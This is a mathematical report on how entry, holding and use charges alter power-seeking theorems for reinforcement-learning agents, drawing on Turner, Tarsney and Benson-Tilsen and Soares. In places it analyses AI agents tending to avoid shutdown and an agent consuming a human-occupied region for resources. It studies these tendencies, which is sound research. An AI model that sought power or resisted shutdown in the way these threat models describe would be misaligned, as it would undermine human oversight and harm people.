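An agent can be charged for a larger set of options in three ways. An entry charge applies once, when the agent reaches the set. A holding charge applies at every step the agent stays in the set, like the charge on powered memory cells. A use charge applies only when the agent takes one of the extra options. The effects of these charges differ more as the agent becomes more far-sighted.

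### A fee on entry

Put all three of Pac-Man's resting places one step from the start, with death on the left and the two fruits on the right. He pays a fee F when he goes right and nothing afterwards. A resting place with reward x is then worth γx/(1 − γ) at the start, because the rewards begin one step later. If y is the reward of the better fruit, going right is better when

γy/(1 − γ) − F > γx/(1 − γ), or y − x > F(1 − γ)/γ (worked out here).

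The fee is therefore equivalent to a surcharge of F(1 − γ)/γ per step. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the break-even surcharge for two outcomes against one was 0.168, so the break-even fee is

F = 0.168 × γ/(1 − γ) (worked out here).

| Discount rate γ | 2 outcomes against 1 | 10 against 1 | 100 against 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| 0.99 | 16.7 | 40.5 | 48.5 |
| 0.999 | 168 | 409 | 490 |

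Raising the discount factor γ increases the break-even fee much more than adding outcomes does. At γ = 0.9, the break-even fee stays below 4.5 however many outcomes there are, but raising γ to 0.99 multiplies it by 11. For a given fee F, survival is more likely than death to be optimal if γ is above F/(F + 0.168). This threshold is 0.856 for a fee of 1, 0.983 for a fee of 10 and 0.998 for a fee of 100.

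The break-even fee is lower when the resting places are farther away, because Pac-Man is charged immediately but has to wait for the reward. If all the resting places are ten steps away and the journeys earn nothing, the break-even fee at γ = 0.9 falls from 1.5 to 0.59 (this report's calculation).

An agent that has to decide before it learns its reward function would accept a slightly smaller charge, at most γ/(6(1 − γ)), or 16.5 at γ = 0.99. Turner and colleagues remark that optimality probability reflects a median, while POWER reflects a mean. Here, the better fruit's advantage over death has a median of 0.168 and a mean of 1/6.

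### Entry fees under average reward

As γ approaches 1, the surcharge F(1 − γ)/γ shrinks to zero. An entry fee of any fixed size therefore has no effect on average reward, and Theorem 6.13 holds as published. If a robot must spend 1,000 units to open the door to a wing with three rooms, and all rooms carry the same charge for occupancy, the theorem gives the same majority as it would if opening the door were free.

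The discount rate at which discounted agents match this result depends on the rewards. Suppose the fee is 20 and the task rewards are 10, 5 and 0. Survival is optimal under four of the six permutations of these rewards if γ is above 0.8, two if γ is between 0.67 and 0.8, and none below that. With the same fee and rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, γ must be above 0.976 for survival to be optimal under four. Every orbit without ties has a threshold below 1, but no single threshold works for all orbits (derived here). Turner and colleagues left the connection between average reward and discount rates near 1 to future work.

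#### When a fee breaks a tie

Ties are an exception, and they depend on what "optimal at γ = 1" means. Turner and colleagues define average-optimal policies as all those with the highest average reward. They define optimal policies at γ = 1 more strictly, as those that remain optimal as γ approaches 1.

The stricter test takes early rewards into account. A policy's long-run average reward is its gain, and its bias is the total amount by which its rewards exceed or fall short of that average along the way. As *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) explains, two policies with the same gain can earn different rewards before they settle down, and the bias captures this difference. For γ close to 1, a policy's value is approximately

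gain/(1 − γ) + bias.

An entry fee of F lowers the bias by F and does not change the gain. When γ is close enough to 1, the fee can't outweigh a difference in gain, but among policies with equal gain it can affect which is optimal.

If going right carries a fee of 0.01 in the earlier orbit of 10, 10 and 0, the two arrangements that tied on average reward still tie, so survival is still optimal in more arrangements than death. Under the stricter test, going left in a tied arrangement has a bias of −10 and going right has −10.01, so death is optimal in two arrangements and survival in one. The γ = 1 case of Proposition 6.9 therefore fails for any positive fee, while Theorem 6.13 still holds (worked out here). If rewards come from a continuous IID distribution, exact ties have probability zero and the two tests give the same probabilities.

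Policies that pass the stricter test are called Blackwell-optimal. Boone (2023), in *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?*, notes that they are a subset of the policies with the best bias, and that there are few explicit bounds on how close to 1 the discount rate must be before only these policies remain optimal. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) describes the full sequence of tests, which compare policies by gain, then bias, then higher-order corrections. At least one policy always passes them all.

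Some learning algorithms use the first two tests directly. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) presents one that maximises gain first and then bias, because gain alone ignores what happens before the agent settles into its long-run behaviour. An agent that successfully maximised both in that order would avoid the 0.01 fee whenever the gains were equal.

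### A charge for holding

Now suppose that going right is free, but Pac-Man is charged c for every step he rests at a fruit. The charges total γc/(1 − γ), which grows with the horizon as the rewards do. The common factor cancels, so going right is better when y − x > c, whatever the discount rate (worked out here). The break-even charge for two outcomes against one is therefore 0.168 per step at any γ and under average reward.

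At γ = 0.99, a fee of 16.7 and a holding charge of 0.168 have the same discounted total. The table shows how often survival is optimal when the same two charges apply to agents with other horizons.

| Discount rate γ | Entry fee of 16.7 | Holding charge of 0.168 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 65% | 50% |

If an agent pays both a fee F and a holding charge c, the total surcharge per step is c + F(1 − γ)/γ. With F = 5 and c = 0.1, survival is more likely than death to be optimal when γ is above 0.987. If c is raised to 0.2, no value of γ is high enough (worked out here).

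A version of Theorem 6.13 with holding charges must therefore compare long-run costs. The earlier result for copies that cost no more than their originals still holds when the recurrent state distribution d and the long-run resource use per step k replace f and κ (worked out here). The cost of reaching an option doesn't appear in the condition, so the robot's 1,000-unit door doesn't affect the result. But if each room behind the door used an extra 0.01 units per step at a price of 1, the general result would fail, because the agent would always prefer the cheaper room in any orbit whose rewards all lie within 0.01 of each other.

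#### Telling fees from holding charges

Which of these results applies depends on whether the agent pays once or repeatedly, not on what the payment is called. A toll is an entry fee if the agent passes the gate once. If the agent goes back and forth through the gate forever and pays 2 on every second step, the toll is a holding charge of 1 per step. A maintenance bill of 30 every 100 steps is a holding charge of 0.3 per step. Rent on the corridor is an entry fee, because Pac-Man spends only one step there.

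In a finite MDP, the discounted payments of any fixed policy are the sum of a holding charge, ck/(1 − γ), and a remainder that stays bounded as γ approaches 1 (worked out here). The remainder has the same effect as an entry fee, so only k matters under average reward.

#### Paying to wait

A charge for keeping options open may also end once the agent chooses one. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes an agent that can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. If the agent's desires are random, it will probably wait on the first day, because it is likely to prefer at least one of the later prizes to today's.

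Suppose each prize has a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each day of waiting carries a charge of 0.1. With five prizes, the agent takes the first with probability 0.42, compared with 0.20 when waiting is free. Adding more prizes barely changes the 0.42, because the charge for waiting ten days is 1, which is as much as any prize can be worth. With an unlimited supply, the agent still takes the first prize with probability 0.41 (worked out here), whereas it would almost never do so if waiting were free.

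### A charge only on use

The agent in the earlier example can survive and do nothing, which brings about the same outcome as its death. A charge on survival made this option strictly worse than dying. Suppose instead that surviving and doing nothing are both free, and that a charge of p per step applies only if the agent brings about one of the other outcomes.

Survival can then never be worse than death. If the larger set D contains every option in D′ at the same price, its best charged value is

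W(D, r) = the larger of W(D′, r) and W(extras, r) ≥ W(D′, r) (worked out here).

This holds for every reward function r and every charge on the extras, without permuting the rewards. An agent can ignore the extras if the charge outweighs their benefit. The table shows how many of the six arrangements of the task rewards 10, 5 and 0 make survival better than, equal to or worse than death.

| Charge per step | Charge on using the extras | Charge on surviving |
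|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 better, 2 equal, 0 worse | 4 better, 2 equal, 0 worse |
| 1 | 4 better, 2 equal, 0 worse | 4 better, 0 equal, 2 worse |
| 6 | 2 better, 4 equal, 0 worse | 2 better, 0 equal, 4 worse |
| 11 | 0 better, 6 equal, 0 worse | 0 better, 0 equal, 6 worse |

Survival is strictly better equally often under a use charge and a charge on surviving. In the remaining cases, it ties with the alternative under the use charge and is worse under the charge on surviving. With uniform rewards and a charge of 0.5, for example, survival is strictly better with probability 0.21 under either charge. An agent that breaks ties with a coin toss would survive with probability 0.60 under the use charge (worked out here).

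The guarantee holds only if the larger set contains the smaller set's actual options. If it contains only relabelled versions of them at the same charge, some agents will prefer the smaller set, and the weaker result about most reward functions applies instead.

Use charges reduce the entry charge an agent would accept, but never below zero. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 doesn't yet know its reward function, and rewards are uniformly distributed. For access to two extra outcomes, it would accept an entry charge of up to 24.8 if neither has a use charge, 18.6 if each has a use charge of 0.1, and 3.6 if the use charge is 0.5 (calculated for this report).

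### Having power and paying for it

This guarantee is close to Gallow's remark about cost-free abilities, which is equally true of trivial things such as cost-free birthday candles or a cost-free ability to dance the Macarena. Larger menus also have drawbacks, because an agent has to spend time deliberating over them and its rivals may resent them. These drawbacks arise whether or not the agent ever uses the extra options, so they act as entry or holding charges and can make the larger menu worse.

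Gallow also distinguishes between whether something is worth having and whether it is wise to pursue it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many goals, but Gallow doesn't value the money more than the time it would take to earn it, and the attempt might fail. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* makes a similar point about robbing a bank. The money would be useful, but a person who also cares about fairness and other people's welfare would not rob the bank even with no risk of being caught.

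One reply is that acquiring resources would have only small drawbacks for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming the drawbacks are small means assuming something about the agent's desires. The charged MDP separates the agent's ability from its desires. Greater ability could reduce the number of units an action consumes, but whether the remaining charge is large depends on how much task rewards differ, which ability alone does not determine.

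### Larger sets of lotteries

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* compares options without assuming an MDP. Each position gives the agent a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. Tarsney defines several power relations between positions, two of which don't involve relabelling:

- **Inclusion.** The stronger position offers every lottery that the weaker one does, and at least one more.
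- **Interiority.** Every lottery in the weaker position lies strictly inside the stronger position's set, so the agent can improve on it in any direction.

Under inclusion, an agent with random utilities is more likely than not to choose the stronger position. This isn't certain, because its favourite lottery may be available in both positions, and then it chooses between them at random. Under interiority, it chooses the stronger position with probability 1, because there it can improve on its favourite lottery from the weaker position by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. The only exceptions are agents that value all outcomes equally, which have probability zero.

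Tarsney's point that agents may accept some loss or risk for more options is therefore stronger under interiority, where an agent will accept any loss or risk that is small enough. An example shows how a fixed charge and a risk differ. In the weaker position, each of three outcomes has a probability of one third. The stronger position lets the agent move 10 percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. The agent does best by moving probability from the worst outcome to the best, which raises expected utility by 0.1 times the difference in utility between them.

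If the stronger position has an entry fee of 0.02, only agents with a difference above 0.2 will choose it. With utilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, about 10% of agents refuse at that fee, and half refuse at a fee of 0.05 (calculated for this report). Any positive fee breaks the result that agents choose the stronger position with probability 1, because Tarsney's conditions always give nearly indifferent agents some positive probability.

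If the charge is a risk of ending up with the agent's worst outcome instead of a fee, every agent that isn't completely indifferent accepts a risk below 13%, however small the differences in its utilities (worked out here). Unlike a fixed fee, the possible loss shrinks by the same factor as the possible gain when all the utilities shrink, so the decision doesn't change.

Information is a special case of inclusion. Free information never removes lotteries from an agent's set, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Tarsney connects this to Good's theorem, which states that free information never has negative value for an expected-utility maximiser. A charge for information is an entry fee, because the agent pays before it knows whether the information will help. If a prize worth 1 is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, looking first raises the expected value of choosing from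 0.5 to 1, so the agent should look only if the charge is less than 0.5.

Which position an agent would pay for also depends on how its utilities are spread across outcomes. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of random agents. In the proof, Tarsney compares the power to rule out any one outcome with the power to make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With ten outcomes, an agent that values nine at 1 and one at 0 would pay up to 0.083 to have the first power instead of the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0 would pay up to 0.139 to have the second instead (calculated here from Tarsney's construction).

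Tarsney leaves most numerical questions to future research and finds one of them especially interesting: how likely an agent is to seek power when it has only a limited chance of success and failure would leave it worse off.

### Resources as a limit instead of a price

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models resources explicitly but does not charge for them. Its universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At each step the agent divides its pool of resources among the regions and takes an action in each. The resources it allocates to a region determine which actions it can take there, and those actions can consume resources or produce more.

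In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent's utility is the sum of the utilities of the regions' final states. (Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* restates the model with utility summed over time.) Spending a unit of a resource doesn't lower utility directly, and matters only if the agent could have used that unit for something better. Including extra resources carries no charge and can only widen the choice of actions, so Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that extra resources are never detrimental.

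Their theorems are about a "cheap lunch", a plan for one region that preserves all the resources it borrows and at some point produces new ones. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make but later repay it. The theorems cover the case where the agent doesn't care what happens in a region and has enough spare resources for a cheap lunch there.

- Theorem 1: some optimal strategy takes an action that produces new resources in that region.
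- Theorem 2: if those resources allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them, every optimal strategy does so.
- Theorem 3: the same holds for an agent that does care about the region, if the improvement elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

The limit in Theorem 3 has the same effect as an entry fee. It is the largest one-off loss that the gain from extra resources might have to offset.

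Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a universe made of bits. The agent can destroy a bit to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible, with a different weight for each region. If it gives one region no weight and there are enough 0s elsewhere, it destroys all the bits in that region, or all but one.

A charge on energy can remove the agent's reason to burn a region it doesn't value. If each unit of energy spent carries a charge of c, changing a 0 to a 1 in a region with weight w gains w − c. An agent with weights of 1 still burns the unvalued region for fuel when the charge is 0.5, but at 1.5 it has no use for the energy and can leave the region alone (this report's calculation). Doubling all the weights makes the energy worth using again, whereas in the original model it doesn't affect the agent's behavior.

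Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that the cost of acquiring resources is unlikely to protect the region where humans live, because each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about ten times that much chemical energy in biomass. Their argument compares the resources an agent gains with those it spends. A fixed charge also requires comparing the charge for each unit with the utility the agent can get from it, and abundant energy does not determine the result of that comparison.

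Thorstad objects that the region's weight is an input to the model. Designers could give the human region a high weight, and the same theorems would then imply that the agent moves resources into it. A high weight can stop the agent from stripping the region by making the bits there more valuable to keep. A high per-unit charge can also stop it, by making energy from every region less worth using.

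## Decision-makers that do not maximise

The counts so far assume an agent that always takes the option with the highest value after the charge. Turner and Tadepalli show that the theorems without a charge do not require this assumption. Agents that settle for "good enough", choose partly at random or even minimise utility also tend to keep options open, because changing the parameters can redirect their choices. A fixed charge affects these types of agent to different degrees, and one type not at all.

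### Retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli write f(X | θ) for the probability that a decision-maker picks an outcome in the set X when its parameter is θ. The parameter can be a utility function, but it doesn't have to be. In one of their examples, the parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6, and the decision-maker lets Pac-Man die only if the number is 1. Exchanging 1 with any other number saves him, so he survives under five of the six parameter values.

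As before, let D′ be the smaller set of outcomes and D the larger. A parameter θ favours D if f(D | θ) > f(D′ | θ), and favours D′ if f(D | θ) < f(D′ | θ). The decision-maker is simply retargetable from D′ to D if a single permutation φ turns every parameter that favours D′ into one that favours D. If the set of allowed parameters also contains all permutations of its members, then in every orbit at least as many parameters favour D as favour D′. For a utility maximiser in Pac-Man, φ can swap the utilities of death and the apple.

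To get a majority of n to one, the decision-maker must be multiply retargetable. For each parameter θ there must be n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions for every variant of θ that favours D′:

- Each permutation turns the variant into one that favours D.
- The result is always an allowed parameter.
- Two different permutations never give the same result, even when they start from different variants.

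By Theorem 3.6, every orbit then contains at least n times as many allowed parameters that favour D as favour D′. This is because applying φ₁ to all the variants that favour D′ gives an equally large group that favour D. Each of the other permutations gives another group of the same size, and by the third condition the groups don't overlap.

Without the third condition, the theorem would be false. Turner and Tadepalli construct a decision-maker whose parameter assigns the numbers 1, 2 and 3, in some order, to Pac-Man's death, the apple and the cherry. It picks death for (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) and (3, 2, 1), and a fruit for the other three orderings. Whenever it picks death, exchanging death's number with either fruit's number makes it pick a fruit instead. But both exchanges lead to the same three orderings, so it picks death for as many orderings as it picks a fruit.

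Theorem A.13 establishes the majority for a large class of rules. A rule is "EU-determined" if its choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the options and on how many options there are. If D contains n copies of D′, and each swap maps the full set of options onto itself, then in each orbit every EU-determined rule favours D for at least n times as many utility functions as it favours D′ for. This holds because relabelling the options and the utilities together leaves the list of expected utilities unchanged, so the rule picks the copy under the new utilities exactly as often as it picked the original under the old ones.

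### Where the charge enters

A charged agent chooses by net value, which depends on both an option's task utility and its resource charge. Permuting the task utilities changes the list of net values. In the earlier example, the list changed from 10, −1 and −6 to 5, 4 and −6. A rule that depends only on net values is therefore not EU-determined in the task utilities, so Theorem A.13 does not apply.

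The result still applies if every swap exchanges options with the same charge, because the list of net values stays the same (worked out here). The weaker condition that no copy carries a higher charge than its original is enough for a maximiser, but not for every decision rule. A utility minimiser chooses the option with the lowest net value, so a surcharge makes an option more attractive to it. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, a minimiser chooses a fruit in four of the six assignments when the surcharge on each fruit is below 5, and in all six when it is above 5 (worked out here).

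Turner and Tadepalli contrast retargetable rules with a "stubborn" rule, which picks the same option whatever its parameter. In their Montezuma's Revenge example, a stubborn decision-maker always climbs down the ladder. A maximiser also picks the same option every time when the stakes are low compared with the surcharge. By this report's calculation, a surcharge of 2 made death the best choice every time in the earlier orbit of 1, 0.5 and 0.

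A single such orbit breaks the theorem. The extreme case is an agent that assigns zero utility to everything. As Turner and Tadepalli point out, permuting a list of zeros doesn't change it, so if a rule favours the smaller set under this utility function, no permutation can make it favour the larger one. With zero utility everywhere, a maximiser that breaks ties at random picks a fruit two thirds of the time if there is no charge, but always picks death if there is any positive charge.

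### Restricting the stakes

One way to repair the theorem is to allow only utility functions that give any two outcomes utilities more than δ apart. Permuting the outcomes preserves these gaps, so this set of functions is closed under permutation.

With gaps this large, a maximiser choosing between one free outcome and n outcomes with a surcharge of δ picks the free outcome only when that outcome has the highest utility. Its lead is then more than δ, so swapping its utility with that of any surcharged outcome reverses the choice, as shown earlier. The n swaps give n different results because each puts the highest utility on a different outcome. All three conditions of Theorem 3.6 therefore hold, and the full majority of n to one returns (worked out here).

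If the options are lotteries, the gaps must be between their expected utilities. Outcomes with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 are far apart, but an even chance of 10 or 0 has the same expected utility as a certain 5.

This repair excludes many agents. If n + 1 utilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, all the gaps exceed δ with probability (1 − nδ)ⁿ⁺¹, provided nδ < 1. At δ = 0.1 this is 51% for three outcomes and zero for eleven, because eleven numbers in that range can't all be more than 0.1 apart. The proof uses only the gap between the best and second-best outcomes, so the restriction need only cover that gap. It then allows 73% of agents with three outcomes and 31% with eleven (calculated for this report). The earlier repair, which required at least half the outcomes to be more than δ below the best, guarantees only a tie or better.

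### Satisficers

A satisficer picks at random among the options worth at least a threshold t. Turner and Tadepalli use a threshold of 3 with the utilities 10, 5 and 0. A fruit with a surcharge of δ meets that threshold only if its task utility is at least 3 + δ, while death still needs only 3. The table shows which outcome is more likely.

| Utility of death | Number of assignments | δ up to 2 | δ above 2 and up to 7 | δ above 7 |
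|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | equal | death | death |
| 5 | 2 | equal | equal | death |
| 0 | 2 | fruit | fruit | nothing acceptable |
| **Votes for fruit and death** | | 2 to 0 | 2 to 2 | 0 to 4 |

By calculations made for this report, the satisficer still tends to survive at surcharges up to 2, is evenly split between survival and death from there up to 7, and favours death above 7. If no option meets the threshold, the definition gives both sets a probability of zero, so the case counts towards neither.

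Even without a charge, the satisficer's tendency is less decisive than the maximiser's. Turner and Tadepalli say that two thirds of the permutations strictly favour the fruits under all four rules they tabulate, but their own figures for the satisficer show only two of the six doing so, with ties in the other four. The theorem still holds because it compares only the permutations with a strict preference, and two in favour of the fruits to none against satisfies a two-to-one bound.

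The repair based on gaps doesn't work for satisficers. With a surcharge of 4, the utilities 10, 5 and 0 are all more than δ apart, but the vote is two to two instead of two to one. If the threshold is 7, death gets two votes and the fruits get none, because a fruit is worth at most 10 − 4 = 6, which is never acceptable, while death is acceptable when its utility is 10.

For a satisficer, the restriction is instead that no outcome may have a task utility of at least t but less than t + δ. The surcharge then never makes an acceptable outcome unacceptable, so the agent chooses as it would without a charge, and Theorem A.13 gives the usual majority (worked out here). Ties do not affect this result. If death and both fruits have utility 10, the threshold is 3 and the surcharge is 4, a satisficer accepts all three and picks a fruit two thirds of the time, whereas a maximiser would always pick death.

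### Boltzmann choosers

A Boltzmann chooser picks each option with probability proportional to e^(v/T), where v is the option's value and T is a positive temperature. It nearly always takes the best option when T is low and chooses almost uniformly at random when T is high.

Suppose one free outcome and n surcharged ones all have the same task utility. The surcharged outcomes are together n·e^(−δ/T) times as likely as the free one, so the chooser prefers the larger set when

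δ < T ln n (worked out here).

At T = 1 the limit is 0.69 for two fruits and 13.8 for a million. A maximiser would switch to the free outcome at any positive surcharge, however many alternatives it had, but the Boltzmann chooser doesn't, because each extra option raises the larger set's total probability even if it is no better than the others.

With unequal utilities, the limit depends on both the temperature and how the utilities are assigned. This table, calculated for this report, gives the surcharge at which death becomes more likely than the two fruits combined, for utilities of 10, 5 and 0.

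| Utility of death | T = 1 | T = 10 | T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 14.5 |
| 0 | 10.0 | 14.7 | 21.5 |

At T = 1 the limits are almost the same as for a maximiser. At T = 20 the chooser is so random that it favours fruit in all six assignments until the surcharge reaches 6.5.

The repair for maximisers also works for Boltzmann choosers. If a Boltzmann chooser is more likely to pick the free outcome than all the others combined, it is also more likely to pick it than any one of them. When the best utility exceeds the second best by more than δ, this requires the free outcome to have the best utility. Swapping that utility with the utility of any surcharged outcome then makes the surcharged outcome alone more likely than the free one (derived in this report).

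### Choosing at random

An agent that picks at random among the three final states, one of which is death, survives two thirds of the time. It ignores utilities and charges, so adding a charge doesn't change this probability. Turner and Tadepalli count the agent as trivially retargetable because no parameter setting makes it favour death.

This agent picks a random destination and then travels there, rather than picking a random move at every step. Turner and Tadepalli compare the first to driving to a random place and the second to turning the steering wheel at random. With random moves, Pac-Man has a 50% chance of walking into the ghost on his first step.

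A related problem arises for agents that choose their first action by that action's own reward. Suppose that in Montezuma's Revenge every first action except climbing down were fatal. Most permutations of the action rewards would then favour a fatal action, by four to one, although most reward functions over later states would favour climbing down. An agent that tends to choose from the larger set of actions therefore tends to survive only if those actions lead to survival.

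Two of the rules in Turner and Tadepalli's list fall between random choice and maximisation. One draws k options at random and takes the best. The other, called a quantilizer, picks at random from the top fraction q of options. Suppose there are 100 surcharged outcomes and one free outcome, with a surcharge so high that the free outcome always ranks first.

- A maximiser always takes the free outcome.
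- The best-of-k rule takes it whenever it appears among the k draws. With draws that allow repeats, its probability exceeds one half only if k is at least 70.
- A quantilizer with q = 10% takes it with probability 1/(101 × 0.1), or 9.9%.

By this report's own calculation, raising the surcharge further does not change any of these probabilities. A quantilizer with q = 10% therefore has a tendency of about nine to one towards the larger set at any surcharge. The calculation requires every option to be equally likely before the ranking, as does Turner and Tadepalli's proof for quantilizers.

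### Objectives built from features

An orbit contains every way of assigning utilities to outcomes, but designers rarely give each state its own number. They reward features they can observe, such as the dots Pac-Man eats. Most permutations of such an objective would reward a scattered collection of states that no designer would choose.

Turner has extended the argument to any set of plausible objectives, provided that exchanging utilities as the proof requires turns each plausible objective that favours the smaller set into another plausible objective. Turner and Tadepalli's general lemma requires this only for objectives that favour the smaller set, so the exchange may make other objectives implausible.

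Basing reward on features can strengthen or weaken the tendency. In one of Turner's examples, an agent can settle on a triangle or a blank square on the left, or on a circle, a star or a blank square on the right. If each square can have its own reward, the published bound guarantees only that going right is at least as good as going left for half of every orbit. If the reward depends only on the shape, the comparison is between one shape on the left and two on the right, and the bound rises to two thirds. But if the only features are "alive" and "dead", exchanging their weights gives a split of one to one, even in an environment where the original split was a thousand to one.

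In Montezuma's Revenge, a player who stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing. A player who leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. Turner and Tadepalli derive a three-to-one majority for leaving by swapping the key's weight with the weight of each of these three items.

#### Features whose sign defeats the swap

In another of Turner's examples, the features are the agent's horizontal and vertical coordinates, x and y. If it goes left it can reach (−1, 0) or (−1, −1), and if it goes right it can reach (1, 0) or (1, 1). The two sides have equally many options, but permuting the features cannot map one side onto the other, because it only exchanges x with y and never turns −1 into 1. If the weights on x and y are −2 and −1, the best position on the left is worth 3 and the best on the right is worth −2. Exchanging the weights changes the second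 figure to −1, so the agent goes left for every member of this orbit. It goes right for every member of an orbit with two positive weights.

A resource charge can be one of these features, with a weight that is always negative. In Pac-Man, four features can describe each outcome: death, apple, cherry and fuel. Death is (1, 0, 0, 0), the apple is (0, 1, 0, 1) and the cherry is (0, 0, 1, 1). With a surcharge of 6, the plausible weights are the six arrangements of 10, 5 and 0 on the first three features, with −6 on fuel. This set is closed under permutations of the first three weights. But exchanging the first two features turns death into (0, 1, 0, 0), which isn't available because Pac-Man can't have the apple without burning fuel.

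One can instead drop the fuel feature and include the fuel charge in the utilities of the outcomes. Death is then (1, 0, 0) and the apple is (0, 1, 0), so exchanging them works again. However, the exchange now moves the fuel charge to death, which produces an implausible objective. Each description therefore fails one condition of the theorem. In the first, the larger set contains no copy of the smaller one, and in the second, the set of plausible utilities is no longer closed under the exchange (worked out here).

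The size of the fuel weight still matters. If the task weights differ enough, swapping them reverses the choice despite the fuel charge, even though the options are not exact copies. In the coordinate example, making the weights larger while keeping their signs never has this effect.

The effect of the surcharge also depends on its size in Montezuma's Revenge. Turner and Tadepalli also consider an agent that can explore three more rooms and finish with both the key and a sword. If both weights are positive, having both items is always better than staying with the key. If leaving carries a surcharge of δ, the agent should leave only if the sword's weight is above δ, since it can have the key either way. Suppose one item has weight 5 and the other has weight 2. Leaving is then better under both assignments of the weights when δ is 1, only if the sword has weight 5 when δ is 3, and under neither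 when δ is 6 (worked out here).

If all the item weights are negative, the best outcome for the agent is an empty inventory. Without a charge, all the final screens that show an empty inventory are equally good, and most of them require leaving the first room, so an agent that picks one at random usually leaves. With any positive surcharge on leaving, the agent stays in the first room under every permutation of the weights (derived in this report).

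#### Which objectives are plausible

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* interprets orbit counts in a way that depends directly on plausibility. On this reading, an agent that wants to shut down is a lucky accident, because a slightly different design or training environment could easily have given it another permutation of its values. Developers who trained many such agents should therefore expect many to avoid shutdown.

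This interpretation requires that training could have produced the permuted objectives. It also supports holding the charge fixed, because a different training run would not change how much fuel Pac-Man burns.

### Utilities over action histories

Turner found that the tendency to keep options open disappears in deterministic environments when an agent's utility can depend freely on its whole history of actions and observations. A charge on actions might therefore seem to threaten the theorems in a more basic way.

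One of Turner's examples is an agent that sees a grid of black and white pixels and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel on its first step, it "dies", and nothing it does later changes what it sees. The table compares this move with flipping the second pixel first in a four-pixel grid.

| What utility depends on | Possibilities after dying | Possibilities after surviving | Guaranteed majority for surviving |
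|---|---|---|---|
| The final state | 1 | 16 | 16 to 1 |
| All observations | 1 | 4⁴⁹, about 3 × 10²⁹ | about 3 × 10²⁹ to 1 |
| All actions and observations | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | 1 to 1 |

A dead agent can still choose pixels, but its choices have no effect. If its utility depends only on what it sees, death therefore counts as a single possibility. If its utility can also depend on the actions themselves, every useless sequence of choices becomes a separate possibility that some agent might value most. There are then as many histories in which the agent dies as in which it survives, so exchanging their utilities works in both directions and every orbit is evenly divided.

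Subtracting a fixed amount of reward for each action also makes an agent's total reward depend on what it does, but it doesn't add any possibilities. Suppose Pac-Man goes left or right and then presses button A or button B. A gives him the apple and B the cherry if he is alive, but neither does anything if he is dead. If utility can depend on which button he presses, there are four histories, two for each direction. Of the 24 ways to assign four different utilities to these histories, 12 favour each direction.

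If utility depends only on the outcome and every press of B carries a charge of 1, a dead Pac-Man should always press A, since B leads to the same outcome and adds the charge. Death therefore still counts as one possibility, against two for survival. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, survival is better in four of the six assignments, as it was without the charge. If the charge on B is above 5, survival is better in only three of the six, because the cherry is no longer worth choosing over death when the cherry has utility 10 and death has utility 5 (worked out here).

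The even split in Turner's result comes from letting utilities vary independently across all action histories. A fixed price assigns each action one known number, which is the same for every agent in the orbit. Reproducing the even split would require a separate price for each agent and each history, so that an agent's utility minus its price could take any value on any history (worked out here).

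## What the results say about models trained with resource charges

Several recent methods for training language-model agents subtract a charge for each tool call or token (a fragment of text, often part of a word) to save time and money. Whether the results with resource charges apply to such a model depends on how large the charge is relative to the rewards at stake, what it covers, and whether the model still weighs it after training.

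### Two charges with published coefficients

Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *ESearch-R1*, trained a model to direct a simulated robot that receives vague requests, such as "find the cup" in a room with several cups. The robot can drive to an object, ask the user a question, look something up in its memory, or end the task by naming an object. The reward for an attempt is

R = R_task − λ × (sum of the charges for all actions),

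where R_task is 1.0 for success and −0.1 for failure, and λ is 1. Success and failure are therefore 1.1 apart. Dividing each charge by 1.1 gives its size relative to what is at stake (worked out here, assuming that the first question carries the base charge).

| Action | Charge | Share of the difference between success and failure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory lookup | 0.01 | 0.9% |
| First question | 0.5 | 45% |
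| Second question | 0.6 | 55% |
| Driving one unit of distance | 1.0 | 91% |

An action is worth its charge only if it raises the probability of success by more than the percentage in the last column. The charges for two questions total exactly 1.1, so a robot that must ask both to succeed scores no better than one that immediately names the wrong object.

As written, the formula charges failed attempts too. It charges the robot once for each action and nothing for what the robot knows afterwards. Such one-off charges matter less to a far-sighted agent, but they count in full here because each attempt ends with a single task reward. If an observer thought the robot's possible goals had rewards spread uniformly over a range of 1.1, a set of outcomes that required one question would need at least 21 members to be more likely than a single uncharged outcome to contain the best one (this report's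 calculation).

In one of the example reasoning traces, the cost of driving to all four candidate objects is above 50. If that figure uses the same units, the cost is more than 45 times the difference between success and failure, and a robot that maximised the formula would guess instead. Yet Zhou and colleagues report higher success rates than their baselines at about half the total cost. Either the units differ or the trained model is not simply maximising the formula.

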